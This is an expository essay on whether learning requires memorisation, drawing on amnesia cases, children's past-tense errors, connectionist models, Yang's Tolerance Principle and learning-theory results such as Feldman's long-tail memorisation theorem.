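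In *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia*, Elward and Vargha-Khadem (2018) describe a similar patient, Jon, who usually took the lift from the underground station to the street when visiting their laboratory. One day the lift was out of order and he climbed 171 steps. When he arrived, he had no memory of the climb and said he had taken the lift. Asked how he knew, he replied, "I always take the lift!" He had learned what usually happened without being able to recall the individual occasions.

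A larger group of 18 such patients had an average IQ of 95, close to the population average of 100. They averaged only 61 on a comparable memory scale, while matched controls averaged 108. So people can build up general knowledge without being able to recall particular events. But this does not refute the storage claim, because these patients have stored a great many facts, even though they lack memory of the episodes in which they learned them.

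The three patients from 1997 had not necessarily lost the whole hippocampus either. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* (2020) reports that their hippocampal volumes were between 43 and 61 per cent of normal. Some researchers think that even a loss of around 40 per cent means nearly all the neurons have gone. However, Jon's hippocampus was more active when he thought about the few events he could remember than when he thought about events he only knew had happened, which suggests that some of the remaining tissue still worked.

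The age at injury seems to matter too. A woman known as PS, who suffered hippocampal damage at 40, kept the knowledge she already had but was poor at learning new words and the names of newly famous people. Elward and Vargha-Khadem suggest that a young brain can reorganise itself to learn facts in another way. Nobody had compared patients injured young with patients injured as adults on the same tasks.

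One boy's case fits the idea of a slow system that can learn from repetition. Pauly‐Takacs and Moulin (2025), in *Slowly learned but not forgotten*, taught twelve abbreviations to CJ, a 15-year-old with severe amnesia caused by brain tumours and their treatment. He needed far more repetition than his 11-year-old sister, but he knew them all after three weekly sessions. Five years later he could still give nine of the twelve, while she could give three. He rarely knew where he had learned them, and said he had picked up the meaning of IMF from the quiz show *The Weakest Link*. The study compared only one pair of siblings, and CJ may have come across some of the abbreviations again during those five years.

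Studies of adults with amnesia also test exemplar theories. In 1993 Barbara Knowlton and Larry Squire reported that amnesic patients classified new dot patterns as well as other people did, although they were bad at recognising the patterns they had studied. In 1998 Nosofsky and Safa Zaki showed that an exemplar model can produce the same result if amnesia lowers c, which makes memories less distinct. The result therefore doesn't require a stored average, although it looks like evidence for one.

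In the example of the dogs and the cat, halving c to 0.5 lowers the probability of "dog" only from 0.91 to 0.81. But it raises the similarity between a stored item and a new one at distance 1 from 37 to 61 per cent, where an exact copy would score 100 per cent, so old and new items are harder to tell apart. The results from amnesic patients therefore do not settle whether people store an average or only blurred examples.

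### The man who remembered too much

Solomon Shereshevsky, by contrast, remembered details extraordinarily well. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied him for decades and described him in *The Mind of a Mnemonist* (1968). Shereshevsky could repeat long lists of words or numbers, sometimes years after hearing them. Luria once gave him a table whose rows ran 1 2 3 4, 2 3 4 5, 3 4 5 6, and so on. Shereshevsky memorised it as he would any other table, without noticing the pattern. He also found faces hard to remember because they changed so much with a person's mood, and he had trouble following the general sense of a passage.

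*Memory instability as a gateway to generalization* (2018) describes a theory that a memory can become more widely useful when it loses details specific to one situation. Someone who remembered every expression on a friend's face, for example, might find it harder to see what stayed the same. If the theory is right, forgetting some details helps people form general ideas.

But Shereshevsky's difficulty may have come from his vivid mental images rather than from how much he remembered. Words and sounds gave him these images, and he remembered lists by placing them along an imagined street. When he read a story, each word could call up its own picture, and the pictures distracted him from the meaning.

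## Memorised verb forms and the past-tense rule

Many young children say "went" correctly for months, then begin to say "goed" as well, and eventually go back to saying only "went". Psychologists call this U-shaped development, because a graph of accuracy against age falls and then rises. This sequence looks like good evidence that memorising facts must come before understanding patterns. The child seems to memorise "went" first and then discover that English verbs form the past tense with *-ed*, a rule that she applies too widely for a while.

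Adults don't say "goed", so children can't have copied it from them. Children also use the rule on words they have never heard before. In 1958 Jean Berko told children about a man who likes to "rick" and asked what he did yesterday, and they readily answered "ricked". Correction often has little effect. One child said that a teacher "holded" the baby rabbits, and was still saying "holded" after an adult had twice replied with "held".

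### How often children say "goed"

Errors such as "goed" are memorable but rare. In *Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992), Marcus, Pinker and colleagues analysed 11,521 past tenses of irregular verbs in the everyday speech of 83 children and found a median error rate of 2.5 per cent. Most children keep using the correct form far more often than the wrong one, although textbooks often describe a stage in which "goed" replaces "went".

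Some children do get worse at irregular past tenses, however. *Overregularization* (Marcus, Ullman and colleagues, 1990), an earlier version of the study, reports that a boy, Adam, used 424 correct irregular past tenses before his first error. Over the whole period he got 49 of 2,823 wrong, or 1.74 per cent. If that rate had never changed, the chance of starting with 424 correct forms would have been 0.9826⁴²⁴, or about 0.0006. A girl, Sarah, had a similarly improbable run. The records of three other children were too sparse to tell.

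Marcus and colleagues explain the errors with two mechanisms, a memory for irregular forms and a rule that adds *-ed*. Finding "went" in memory blocks the rule, but when a child fails to find it, the rule supplies "goed". Adults can make the same kind of error with the old verb *shend*, meaning to shame. Its past tense is "shent", but anyone who has never heard that form will probably say "shended". The explanation also fits the finding that children make fewer errors on verbs whose past tense their parents use often.

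A low average can hide high error rates for particular verbs, though. One boy, Abe, got "said" wrong only three times in 280, but the past tense of "come" wrong 54 times in 73. Maratsos (2000), in *More overregularizations after all*, argued that most children's overall rates would be low even if they regarded both the correct and the regularised forms as acceptable, and found substantial periods of error in Abe, Adam and Sarah. Maslen, Theakston and colleagues (2004), in *A dense corpus study of past tense and plural overregularization in English*, reported an error rate of about 8 per cent. Occasional memory lapses are a less convincing explanation when a child gets a verb wrong most of the time. But this criticism concerns the cause of the errors, and does not dispute the early run of correct forms.

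### A network without a separate rule

Rumelhart and McClelland's *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986) described a neural network that produced a similar dip without a separate rule. It had 460 input units for the sounds of a verb and 460 output units for the sounds of its past tense. Each unit stood for a combination of features in neighbouring sounds, such as a vowel between two stop consonants. Every input unit was connected to every output unit, and all the connections started at zero. Training strengthened an output unit's connections from the active input units when it was wrongly off and weakened them when it was wrongly on.

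Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network for ten rounds on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. Then they added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and trained it on all 420 for another 190 rounds. For about the first twenty of those rounds, the network favoured forms such as "comed" over the correct forms of the early irregular verbs. It then went back to favouring the correct forms, and by the end it made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

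The dip occurred because the verbs shared connections, as the penguin and the robin did in Rumelhart's other network. Training on hundreds of regular verbs strengthened the connections to *-ed*, including many that "come" also used. Further training on "come" then strengthened the connections that distinguished it from the regular verbs.

In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), Pinker and Prince objected that the dip came from the change in the training material. The dip began exactly when the new verbs arrived, raising the share of regular verbs from 20 to 80 per cent. Adding many irregular verbs instead could have had the opposite effect on the network. In records of three children's speech, Pinker and Prince found that about half of the verbs were regular before, during and after the first errors.

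Plurals are also evidence against this explanation. Only four of the 25 most common English nouns for countable objects have irregular plurals, so children never go through a period when irregular plurals dominate. Yet Adam said "feet" nine times before he first said "foots".

Rumelhart and McClelland based their training schedule on the assumption that children first learn the most common verbs, which are mostly irregular, and that their vocabulary then grows explosively. But according to Marcus and colleagues, that growth usually starts at about eighteen months, more than a year too early to explain the errors. Geoffrey Sampson objected that small samples of speech miss rare verbs, which are mostly regular. Marcus and colleagues therefore estimated how many verbs the samples had missed, and still found no link between the errors and the share of regular verbs. The errors began when children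 started to mark the past tense reliably, instead of saying things like "Yesterday I walk".

### Where later networks leave the dispute

Many of the objections about accuracy do not apply to later networks. The 1986 network recorded which sequences of three sounds a word contained, but not how often each occurred, so it could not distinguish *algal* ("straight") from *algalgal* ("ramrod straight") in the Australian language Oykangand. Kirov and Cotterell argued in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018) that networks which read a word one sound at a time avoid this problem and learn the English past tense almost perfectly. Kirov and Cotterell could not say whether such a network handles regular and irregular verbs by separate internal routes.

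*The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning* (Sabatelli, 2026) tested whether a dip requires any change in the training material. The networks learned to reproduce a wave that followed a simple formula except in one short stretch, where the correct values were 0.8 higher. This stretch represented the irregular verbs and supplied about 15 per cent of the examples throughout training. The networks' answers there were at first about 0.65 above the formula, then fell to 0.43 above it before rising towards the correct 0.8. The dip was deeper when exceptions were rarer.

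This is weaker evidence than it seems. In the part of the stretch that Sabatelli measured, the formula gives an average of about −0.70, so a network that answered 0 everywhere would be about 0.70 above it on average. The early success may mean only that the networks had not yet learned the wave. Of the three other curves Sabatelli tried, only one had no noticeable dip, and it was also the only one whose formula gives values above zero in that stretch. The results still show that performance on exceptions can get worse while the training material stays the same, but these networks may never have memorised the exceptions first, whereas children do memorise "went".

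Networks also differ from people in how they extend irregular patterns. The Spanish verb *poner* ("to put") has a *g* in *pongo* ("I put") and throughout the present subjunctive, but not in its other present-tense forms. Networks can learn this pattern, but *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) found that none of the networks tested extended it to new verbs as Spanish speakers did. According to *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025), how closely networks resemble people depends on their design and training.

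Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it was unclear who had won the debate. The two sides disagree about what a rule is. In 2002 McClelland and Patterson rejected the idea of a rule that applies uniformly to every verb stem, whatever its sound, meaning or frequency, but they did not deny that people learn irregular forms. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) show mathematically in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* that one network can learn a rule and store exceptions to it, but that doesn't establish that children learn verbs this way.

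### How many exceptions a rule can have

A child who hears both "walked" and "went" must somehow decide whether *-ed* is a general rule. The linguist Charles Yang has proposed a formula for this, the Tolerance Principle, which developed from ideas in Yang (2005), in *On productivity*. As Yang (2018), in *A User’s Guide to the Tolerance Principle*, states it, a learner will extend a rule to new words only if

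e ≤ N / ln N,

where N is the number of words the learner knows to which the rule could apply, e is the number of exceptions among them, and ln is the natural logarithm.

Yang derives the formula from the time it takes to find a word's form. Without a rule, a speaker searches a list of all N forms, starting with the most common. Yang assumes that the second most common word is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. The average search then takes N / H steps, where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N and H is roughly ln N. With a rule, the speaker searches only a list of exceptions, but must check all of them before applying the rule to a regular word.

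For nine words, H is 2.83, so searching the full list takes 9 / 2.83 = 3.18 steps on average. If four of the words are exceptions, finding one of those takes 1.92 steps and producing a regular form takes four. The overall average is (4 × 1.92 + 5 × 4) / 9 = 3.08 steps, so the rule saves a little time. With five exceptions the average rises to 3.44, so searching the full list is quicker. The formula gives the same limit of four exceptions, since 9 / ln 9 is about 4.1.

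| Words (N) | N / ln N | Most exceptions allowed | Limit as a share of N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 4 | 43% |
| 100 | 21.7 | 21 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 144.8 | 144 | 14% |

The tolerated share of exceptions falls as vocabulary grows, so knowing fewer words can make a rule easier to find. Suppose 30 per cent of the words in a language are exceptions. A learner who knows ten words has three exceptions, within the limit of four, and will form the rule, but one who knows a hundred has thirty, above the limit of 21, and will not. If Yang is right, a learner who memorises more facts before looking for the pattern may be less likely to find it.

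But a small vocabulary helps only if it doesn't consist mainly of exceptions. Eight of the ten verbs in Rumelhart and McClelland's first list were irregular, twice as many as the formula allows. An English-speaking child therefore needs to learn more verbs before the *-ed* rule becomes worthwhile. In about five million words of speech to children, Yang found 1,022 verbs in the past tense, of which 127 were irregular. The formula allows 147 exceptions, so the *-ed* rule is within the limit. The change from "sing" to "sang" is not, because five of the eight verbs ending in *-ing* in the same material didn't follow that pattern and the formula allows only three exceptions.

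### Learning the plurals of nine nouns

Schuler, Yang and Newport, in *Testing the Tolerance Principle* (2016), tested the formula with an invented language that had nine nouns. Fifteen children, aged five to eight, saw pictures of objects and repeated sentences about them. For some of the children, five nouns formed their plural with "ka" and the other four each had their own ending. For the rest, three nouns took "ka" and six were exceptions. The children then had to give plurals for six nouns they had heard only in the singular.

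When four nouns were exceptions to the rule, children used "ka" for 91.7 per cent of the new plurals, and six of the seven children used it every time. When six nouns were exceptions, the figure was only 16.9 per cent. The children can't simply have copied the most frequent ending, because the regular nouns were the most common ones, and "ka" appeared in 58.3 per cent of the plural sentences even when only three nouns took it. They seem to have responded to how many different nouns followed the rule.

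Unlike the children, twenty adults used "ka" at rates fairly close to those they had heard. With four exceptions, they used it for 65.0 per cent of the new plurals, having heard it 75 per cent of the time. With six, the figures were 51.7 and 58.3 per cent. Schuler and colleagues suggest that adults may be able to track frequencies when there are only a few words, and that with a larger vocabulary they might behave more like children.

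The experiment is good evidence that children can form a rule from very few examples, but weak evidence for Yang's exact formula. Children would have produced the same results by adopting any ending that most nouns take, because five nouns out of nine are a majority and three are not. A larger vocabulary would distinguish between the two explanations. With 100 nouns and 40 exceptions, most nouns follow the rule, but Yang's formula allows only 21 exceptions, so it predicts that children would not form the rule.

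Critics also question whether a sharp limit exists. *The threshold of rule productivity in infants* (2023) contrasts Yang's view with theories in which productivity, a pattern's likelihood of spreading to new words, is a matter of degree. Hans-Olav Enger objected in 2022 that whether a pattern spreads depends on more than the number of words that follow it. Yang agrees, and says he never claimed otherwise. The derivation also assumes that speakers search a list one item at a time, which is as doubtful here as it was in the example of the monkey remembering eagles.

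The formula is even harder to apply to a particular child. If half of a child's 100 verbs were irregular, as Pinker and Prince's counts suggest, she would have 50 exceptions, over the limit of 21, and should never say "goed". Sampson's point about rare verbs may explain the mismatch, since the child probably knows many regular verbs that the recordings missed. But then testing the principle depends on estimating which verbs she knows.

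### Which forms stay in memory

Children must remember some verbs before they can discover the *-ed* rule, so the past tense supports a modest version of the claim that memorising comes first. They may need only a few verbs. Adam produced 31 regular past tenses in the seven months before he first added *-ed* to an irregular verb, but two other children, Naomi and April, first made this error a few days before their first recorded regular past tense. The recordings may have missed earlier regular forms. Susan Ervin suggested in 1964 that some children notice the ending late and then need very little evidence to work out the rule.

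Psychologists often say that children learn "went" by rote, meaning only that the child stores it as a separate item. One child, Adam, said "fell down" ten times in a set of recordings but never "fall" or "falling", so he had probably not yet connected "fell" with "fall". He could still have known what "fell down" meant, since children usually hear such words when people are talking about something that has happened.

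The removal claim fails for irregular verbs, because no rule turns "go" into "went". A speaker who learned the rule and then forgot the exceptions would say "goed" from then on. Something similar has happened to rare verbs such as "geld", whose past tense was once "gelt". People heard "gelt" too rarely to remember it reliably, and the verb became regular. Many adults are similarly unsure about "smote" and "hove". The claim fits regular verbs better, since someone who knows the rule can forget "walked" and still produce it.

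## What learning theory proves about memorisation

The argument that speakers need to remember "went" has a more general form in learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when success on training data carries over to new cases. Some of its theorems give conditions under which a learner can do without most of its examples, while others give conditions under which any learner, human or program, that forgets its examples will make more mistakes than necessary.

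### Choosing from a limited set of rules

Suppose a lamp is connected to some of twenty switches. Flipping a connected switch turns the lamp on if it was off and off if it was on, and the other switches do nothing. When all the switches are down, the lamp is off. Each switch is either connected or not, so there are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible wirings, and just as many ways to set the switches. A learner sees whether the lamp is on for some settings and must predict whether it will be on for new ones.

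Suppose the learner picks any wiring that fits all the examples. A classical theorem gives a number of examples, m, that is enough to make this a good choice:

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

H is the set of rules the learner considers, and |H| is the number of rules in it. With m examples, the chosen rule will be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases, except with probability at most δ. The theorem holds if the correct rule is in H and the examples and new cases come independently from the same source. For the lamp, with ε and δ both 0.05, the formula gives (13.86 + 3.00) / 0.05, or about 337 examples.

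The theorem holds because a rule that is wrong on more than 5 per cent of cases has less than a 0.95 chance of fitting a random example. Its chance of fitting 337 of them is therefore below 0.95³³⁷, or about 0.00000003. Even if all 1,048,576 wirings were this bad, the chance that any of them fit every example would be only about 0.03. So 337 examples are enough, but fewer may do. If the settings are random, every incorrect wiring is wrong half the time, and about 25 examples will nearly always identify the right one.

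A learner who only keeps a table of settings and results knows 337 answers and has no basis for predicting the other 1,048,239, so the table is useful only if the same settings keep coming up. There are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 possible tables, so for this learner the formula gives about 14.5 million examples, far more than there are settings.

### No learning without assumptions

The learner who considered only wirings had an advantage before seeing any examples. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a minimum error rate for learners without such an advantage. If N cases are equally likely and each has one of two labels at random, a learner who has seen n examples will be wrong on average at least (1 − n/N)/2 of the time, because the labels the learner has seen carry no information about the rest. With 337 examples of a lamp that follows no rule, that is 49.98 per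 cent, practically the same as tossing a coin.

A learner therefore cannot infer a pattern from facts unless it already favours some patterns over others. This refutes the most extreme version of the claim that facts must come first, in which the learner starts with nothing else. But it doesn't mean that pupils should learn theories first, because a learner's starting assumptions may be built in, for example as a preference for simple rules or a tendency to treat similar things alike.

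### Compressing the examples, or keeping them all

A learner can write down a wiring in 20 bits, one for each switch, whereas the results of 337 examples take up 337 bits, so finding the wiring compresses the results. At most 2ᵇ rules can be written down in b bits, so by the formula, learning a shorter rule takes fewer examples. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) cites a 1987 paper by Anselm Blumer and colleagues as the source of the idea that simple rules generalise.

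In 1986 Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth studied learners that compress their data by keeping only a few of the examples. Suppose someone wants to work out the minimum height for a fairground ride by watching which of a thousand children are admitted. She can forget all of them except the tallest child turned away and the shortest child admitted, then place the limit between the two. Her limit depends on which of 499,500 possible pairs she keeps, so the argument used for the wirings gives 95 per cent confidence that it will be wrong for at most 1.6 per cent of new children. This supports a modest version of the removal claim, since she can forget 998 of the thousand facts. But she has to keep the other two, or the limit she worked out from them, and she had to know beforehand that height mattered.

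A learner can also generalise without compressing anything. A nearest-neighbour program, which works much like the exemplar models of human categories, stores every example and gives each new case the label of the most similar stored example. In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved that, with unlimited data, the program's error rate is at most twice the lowest possible. It generalises because similar cases usually have the same label. It would do badly on the lamp, because flipping a single connected switch always reverses the answer.

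Large neural networks can also store their examples. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection divided into a thousand classes, and trained a network on them. The network learned 91 per cent of these labels but misclassified 99.9 per cent of new photographs. The formula for small sets of rules is useless here because the network can fit almost any labels. Yet such networks generalise well when the labels are genuine.

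Theorists have since proved that a learner can sometimes fit every training label, including wrong ones, and still predict new cases well. They call this benign overfitting. Roughly, it can happen because a learner with very many adjustable numbers can fit a wrong label with little effect on its other answers. But Feldman notes that in the problems these theorists studied, other learners do as well or better without fitting the wrong labels, so the results don't show that memorising helps.

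### Why it pays to memorise rare cases

Feldman set out to show that memorising can be necessary. He measures how far a learner has memorised the label of an example by comparing two probabilities:

memorisation = P(right on the example after training with it) − P(right on the example after training without it)

Suppose networks trained on an odd photograph of a plane recognise it 95 per cent of the time, and networks trained on everything else recognise it 15 per cent of the time. The photograph's score is 0.80. An ordinary photograph of a plane may score close to zero, because networks trained without it would recognise it too. In expectation, the average score equals the gap between accuracy on training data and accuracy on new data. A network that gets 98 per cent of its training photographs right and 75 per cent of new ones therefore has an average score of about 0.23.

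His argument for memorising concerns kinds of object that appear only once in the training data. Suppose half of all photographs show one of 500 uncommon kinds of object, each appearing in one photograph in a thousand. The other half show one of 500,000 extremely rare kinds, each appearing in one photograph in a million. A learner sees 1,000 photographs and cannot guess the label of a kind it has never seen. On average, about 184 of the uncommon kinds and 500 of the extremely rare kinds will appear exactly once.

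The 184 uncommon kinds will make up 18.4 per cent of future photographs, so remembering their labels will help the learner a lot. The 500 freak kinds will make up only 0.05 per cent, so forgetting their labels would barely affect its accuracy. But the learner has seen only one photograph of each kind and can't tell the uncommon kinds from the freak ones, so it has to memorise all 684 to be sure of keeping the useful 184.

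Feldman's theorem turns this into a formula:

error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (number of single examples the learner gets wrong)

A single example here means the only one of its kind in the training data, and τ (tau) is the average frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once. If α is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind and E stands for the average over kinds, then

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

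The denominator is proportional to the chance that a kind appears exactly once among n examples, and the extra α in the numerator weights each kind by how often it will come up again. In the example with 1,000 photographs, τ is 184/684 × 0.001, or about 0.00027.

Feldman also calculates the loss for a more realistic long tail, the Zipf distribution, which Yang assumed for word frequencies. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, about 17 per cent of the examples are the only ones of their kind, and each one the learner gets wrong adds at least 0.47/50,000 to its error rate. A learner that guesses among ten equally common labels gets nine-tenths of these wrong, so it loses 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points of accuracy. The best possible learner would be wrong about 15 per cent of the time, and this one about 22 per cent. With only two labels, the learner guesses right more often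 and loses about 4 points.

Wrong labels can be worth memorising too. If most labels in a collection are right, a learner with only one example of a kind should trust that example's label, even though the label will sometimes be wrong. The learner should ignore a wrong label when many similar examples contradict it.

The theorem depends on a long tail of rare kinds. Feldman proved that forgetting single examples barely reduces accuracy if no kinds have a frequency near one in n, where n is the number of examples. The theorem also applies only to labels that the learner cannot work out some other way, so it supports the storage claim for the names of capitals but not for products such as 7 × 13.

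### Looking for the long tail in photographs

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the argument on real images. They trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70 per cent of ImageNet, then compared the networks trained on a given photograph with those trained without it. This avoided retraining a network without each example in turn, which would have taken millions of training runs.

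About 32 per cent of the training photographs had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Many were unusual views of an object, and others were outliers or had the wrong label, as the argument predicts. Removing all of these photographs lowered accuracy on new photographs by about 3.4 percentage points. Removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6, so the memorised photographs were slightly more useful than average.

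Individual photographs give more direct evidence that the effect Feldman described occurs in practice. Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs in which memorising one training photograph clearly improved accuracy on a particular test photograph, and the two usually looked alike. The pairs involved 1,462 test photographs, only 2.9 per cent of the total, and 1,298 of these depended strongly on just one training photograph.

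Experiments on privacy also suggest that memorisation improves accuracy. Differentially private training limits how much any one example can change the result, and so how much the learner can memorise. In a study that Feldman cites, it lowered accuracy from 99.2 to 98 per cent on handwritten digits, and from 92.8 to 82.7 per cent on photographs of house numbers. But private training usually adds random noise, which may itself reduce accuracy.

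### Putting rare facts together

In Feldman's argument, remembering a rare case helps a learner recognise others like it. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) proves, for a simple kind of learner, that a memorised fact can also help with cases that resemble nothing in the training data. In the paper's model, each case combines a few features, some common and some very rare, and the correct answer is the sum of the features' values.

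Learning rare features is like working out prices from restaurant bills. Someone who knows that coffee costs 3 and a sandwich costs 5 can work out from a single bill of 20 for coffee, a sandwich and truffles that the truffles cost 12. If she works out the price of saffron from another bill, she can add up a bill with both truffles and saffron, although she has never seen them together. The proof relies on most training cases having at most one rare feature, since a bill with two unknown items gives only the sum of their prices. If the training answers contain random errors, each rare feature that the learner has seen only once adds to the error on the new combination.

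Zhou and colleagues also tested neural networks that had to add up the digits in three handwritten images. Nines were rare in training, and most test cases with a nine were combinations that the networks had never seen. A network that processed each image separately before combining the results did well, but one that took in all three images together did much worse. In another test, some training cases included a character from an unfamiliar alphabet that appeared only once. The first type of network could handle two of these characters together, but it did much worse when a limit on the size of its internal numbers stopped it from memorising its training data.

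This supports a stronger version of the storage claim, because a stored fact is useful far beyond the case where the learner encountered it. But the learner in the proof could only represent sums, and the successful network was built to treat each image separately, so neither had to learn from the facts how to combine them.

### How much of each example to keep

Sometimes a learner must remember nearly everything about an example, not just its label. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, illustrate this with strings of random bits. The learner sees a string up to a random point. Later it sees the same string up to another point, which may be earlier, and has to predict the next bit. It doesn't know in advance which bit it will need, so it must remember almost all the bits it saw. If the string has 1,000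 bits, the learner sees about 500 on average. To come within one percentage point of the lowest possible error, it must retain at least 430 bits of information about them.

A learner may also have to remember details that turn out not to matter. Suppose birds have 10,000 features, each present or absent. Every species has about 100 fixed features, and the rest vary at random from bird to bird. Someone who has seen one bird of a species cannot tell its fixed features from its accidental ones. Brown and colleagues proved that any learner with close to the lowest possible error must retain information about such birds in proportion to the number of features, although most of that information does not help tell species apart.

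They also trained programs on artificial data of this kind and tried to reconstruct the examples from the programs' answers alone. For examples that were the only ones of their class, they recovered over 97 per cent of the bits on average.

A learner that sees more examples of a class can forget more of their irrelevant details. Two birds of the same species will differ on about half of their accidental features, so the learner can ignore those. Five birds will all agree on only about one in sixteen. Fixed features then make up a larger share of the features the birds have in common, and a small selection of these is enough to recognise the species. Feldman and colleagues proved that the irrelevant information a learner must keep falls roughly as d/4ⁿ, where n is the number of examples of the class and d is the number of features. Going from one bird to five cuts it by a factor of about 256.

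The memory requirement falls more slowly when a species differs from other birds only slightly, but in every feature. Two birds of the species are then weakly correlated on each feature, say 0.01 when there are 10,000 features. The proof uses a strong data processing inequality, a theorem that limits how much information survives a noisy step. Here, the information a learner has about a new bird is at most 0.01², or one ten-thousandth, of what it has retained about the first. To be right two-thirds of the time, it needs at least a third of a bit about the new bird, so it must have kept about 3,300 bits about the first, nearly all of them about that individual and not its species. With ten birds, each retained bit gives about ten times as much information about a new one, so about 330 bits are enough. In general, the requirement falls as d/n, where d is the number of features and n is the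 number of birds seen.

This is good mathematical support for the removal claim, as far as it concerns incidental details. A learner needs those details while it has few examples of a kind and can discard them once it has more. But it can't tell from one example which details to discard, and a long tail always includes kinds it has met only once. It must also keep whatever identifies the species.

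### Learning a rule and its exceptions together

A learner may also have to remember facts that contradict a rule it is trying to learn, as a child does with "went" when learning to add "-ed" for the past tense. Farné and colleagues study this in their Rules-and-Facts model. Each case is a long list of random numbers. A hidden rule multiplies the numbers by fixed weights, adds them up, and labels the case positive or negative by the sign of the total. Most training cases get their label from the rule, but a fraction f get theirs from a coin toss. These randomly labelled cases are the facts, and the learner isn't told which ones they are.

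Farné and colleagues measure two errors. The generalisation error is how often the learner breaks the rule on new cases, and the memorisation error is how often it gets the facts wrong when it sees them again. A learner that follows the rule perfectly gets half the facts wrong, because the facts' labels have nothing to do with the rule.

A learner that can only add up weighted numbers cannot make its errors on the rule and on the facts low at the same time. Limiting the size of its weights helps it find the rule but makes it forget more facts, and loosening the limit does the opposite.

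Another type, called a kernel learner, compares each new case with all the stored ones and adds up their contributions. Its measure of similarity can be as simple as

similarity = aρ + bρ²,

where ρ is the correlation between two cases, and a and b set the importance of each part. Two random cases have a correlation near zero. If ρ is 0.01, for example, then ρ² is only 0.0001. But the correlation of a case with itself is 1, so both parts count fully when a stored case comes up again. The learner can use the squared part to correct its answer for a particular fact with almost no effect on other cases. It learns the rule through the first part, which combines small contributions from many cases.

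The learner does best when the two parts are in the right balance. If it trains by reducing its squared errors, this balance is

a/b = 1 / (π / (2(1 − f)²) − 1).

The ratio a/b should be about 1.06 when 10 per cent of the cases are facts, and about 0.69 when 20 per cent are, because more facts require more of the squared part. At these ratios the learner remembers every fact and also learns the rule as well as any learner of its type can. With 10 per cent facts and a little over two examples for each number in the list, its error on new cases is 20.8 per cent, compared with 20.1 per cent for the best possible method.

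If a/b is higher, the learner can reach the same error on the rule only by forgetting some facts. If a/b is lower, the learner remembers the facts but learns the rule less well. With hinge loss, another common measure of error during training, no balance fully achieves both aims. Four times as much data eventually halves a kernel learner's error on the rule, while the best possible method would cut it to a quarter.

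Real neural networks can do better than these simple learners. Farné and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 6,144 photographs, 1,228 of which showed cars with random labels. They then adjusted only the last step of each network to get the best results on new cats and dogs. A two-layer network with random, untrained features forgot the labels of many cars. A trained four-layer network was much better at telling cats from dogs and still gave every car its assigned label. The experiment does not show whether the extra depth caused the difference.

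In this model, nothing in the data lets the learner distinguish a fact from a mistake. Farné and colleagues judge success differently from work on benign overfitting, since they want the learner to remember the odd labels rather than merely tolerate them. However, the facts make the rule harder for the learner to find. Farné and colleagues mention the idea that memory "may serve as a scaffold for abstraction" only as a subject for future work.

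### What counts as memorising

Whether learning requires memorisation depends partly on what "memorisation" means. In 2017 Devansh Arpit and colleagues concluded that it doesn't, because they had made networks worse at fitting random labels without making them much worse at recognising new images. Feldman and Zhang reply that Arpit and colleagues used "memorisation" informally, for fitting a whole set of random labels. When trained on genuine labels, the same networks still fitted them almost perfectly but made many more mistakes on new images than on the training images, so by Feldman's definition they had memorised some of those labels.

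Feldman's definition also has a gap. A programmer could alter a network to give wrong answers for exactly the photographs it trained on without changing its accuracy on new ones, because the same photograph almost never turns up twice. By the definition, the altered network would have memorised none of the training labels, yet it would still use what it had learned from an ostrich in the training data to recognise other ostriches. To extend his theorem to photographs, Feldman therefore has to assume that a learner tends to treat a training example and others of the same kind alike.

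Researchers who study language models have added several more definitions, and *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) lists five. One common test is whether a model will continue a passage from its training text word for word. Feldman and colleagues object that such tests can't separate useful knowledge, such as the capital of a country, from irrelevant details.

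Memorising can also mean leaving evidence of which examples a learner trained on. Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure Inequalities*, consider someone who inspects a trained model and tries to pick out its training examples from a mixture of old and new ones. If the model contains little information about which examples were which, and the set is large, anyone who picks out 30 per cent of the training examples will also wrongly pick out nearly 30 per cent of the new ones. The person watching the fairground queue keeps almost no evidence of which children they saw, whereas a nearest-neighbour program stores a record of every child.

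### What a learner must hold while it learns

The theorems about memorisation mostly concern what a learner retains after training. Feldman treats the training data as an unordered collection, so his result is the same whether the learner meets the common kinds of example first or last. It therefore cannot support or refute the claim that memorising facts must come before understanding. It also does not distinguish a fact learned by rote from one learned with understanding.

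A theorem about the lamp comes closer to the idea of scaffolding, because it concerns the memory a learner needs while learning. Suppose examples arrive one at a time and the learner can't go back to earlier ones. It can store about twenty settings with their results, which takes roughly 420 bits, and then solve a set of equations for the wiring. The wiring takes only 20 bits to store, and the learner can then forget the examples. Alternatively, it can guess a wiring, test it on new examples until it fails, and try another. This takes little memory but about a million examples on average.

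Brown and colleagues describe a 2016 proof by Ran Raz that a learner with d switches needs either memory that grows in proportion to d² or a number of examples that grows exponentially with d. For this problem, any practical learner must store about as much information as the examples contain before it can find the rule, although it doesn't need the examples afterwards.

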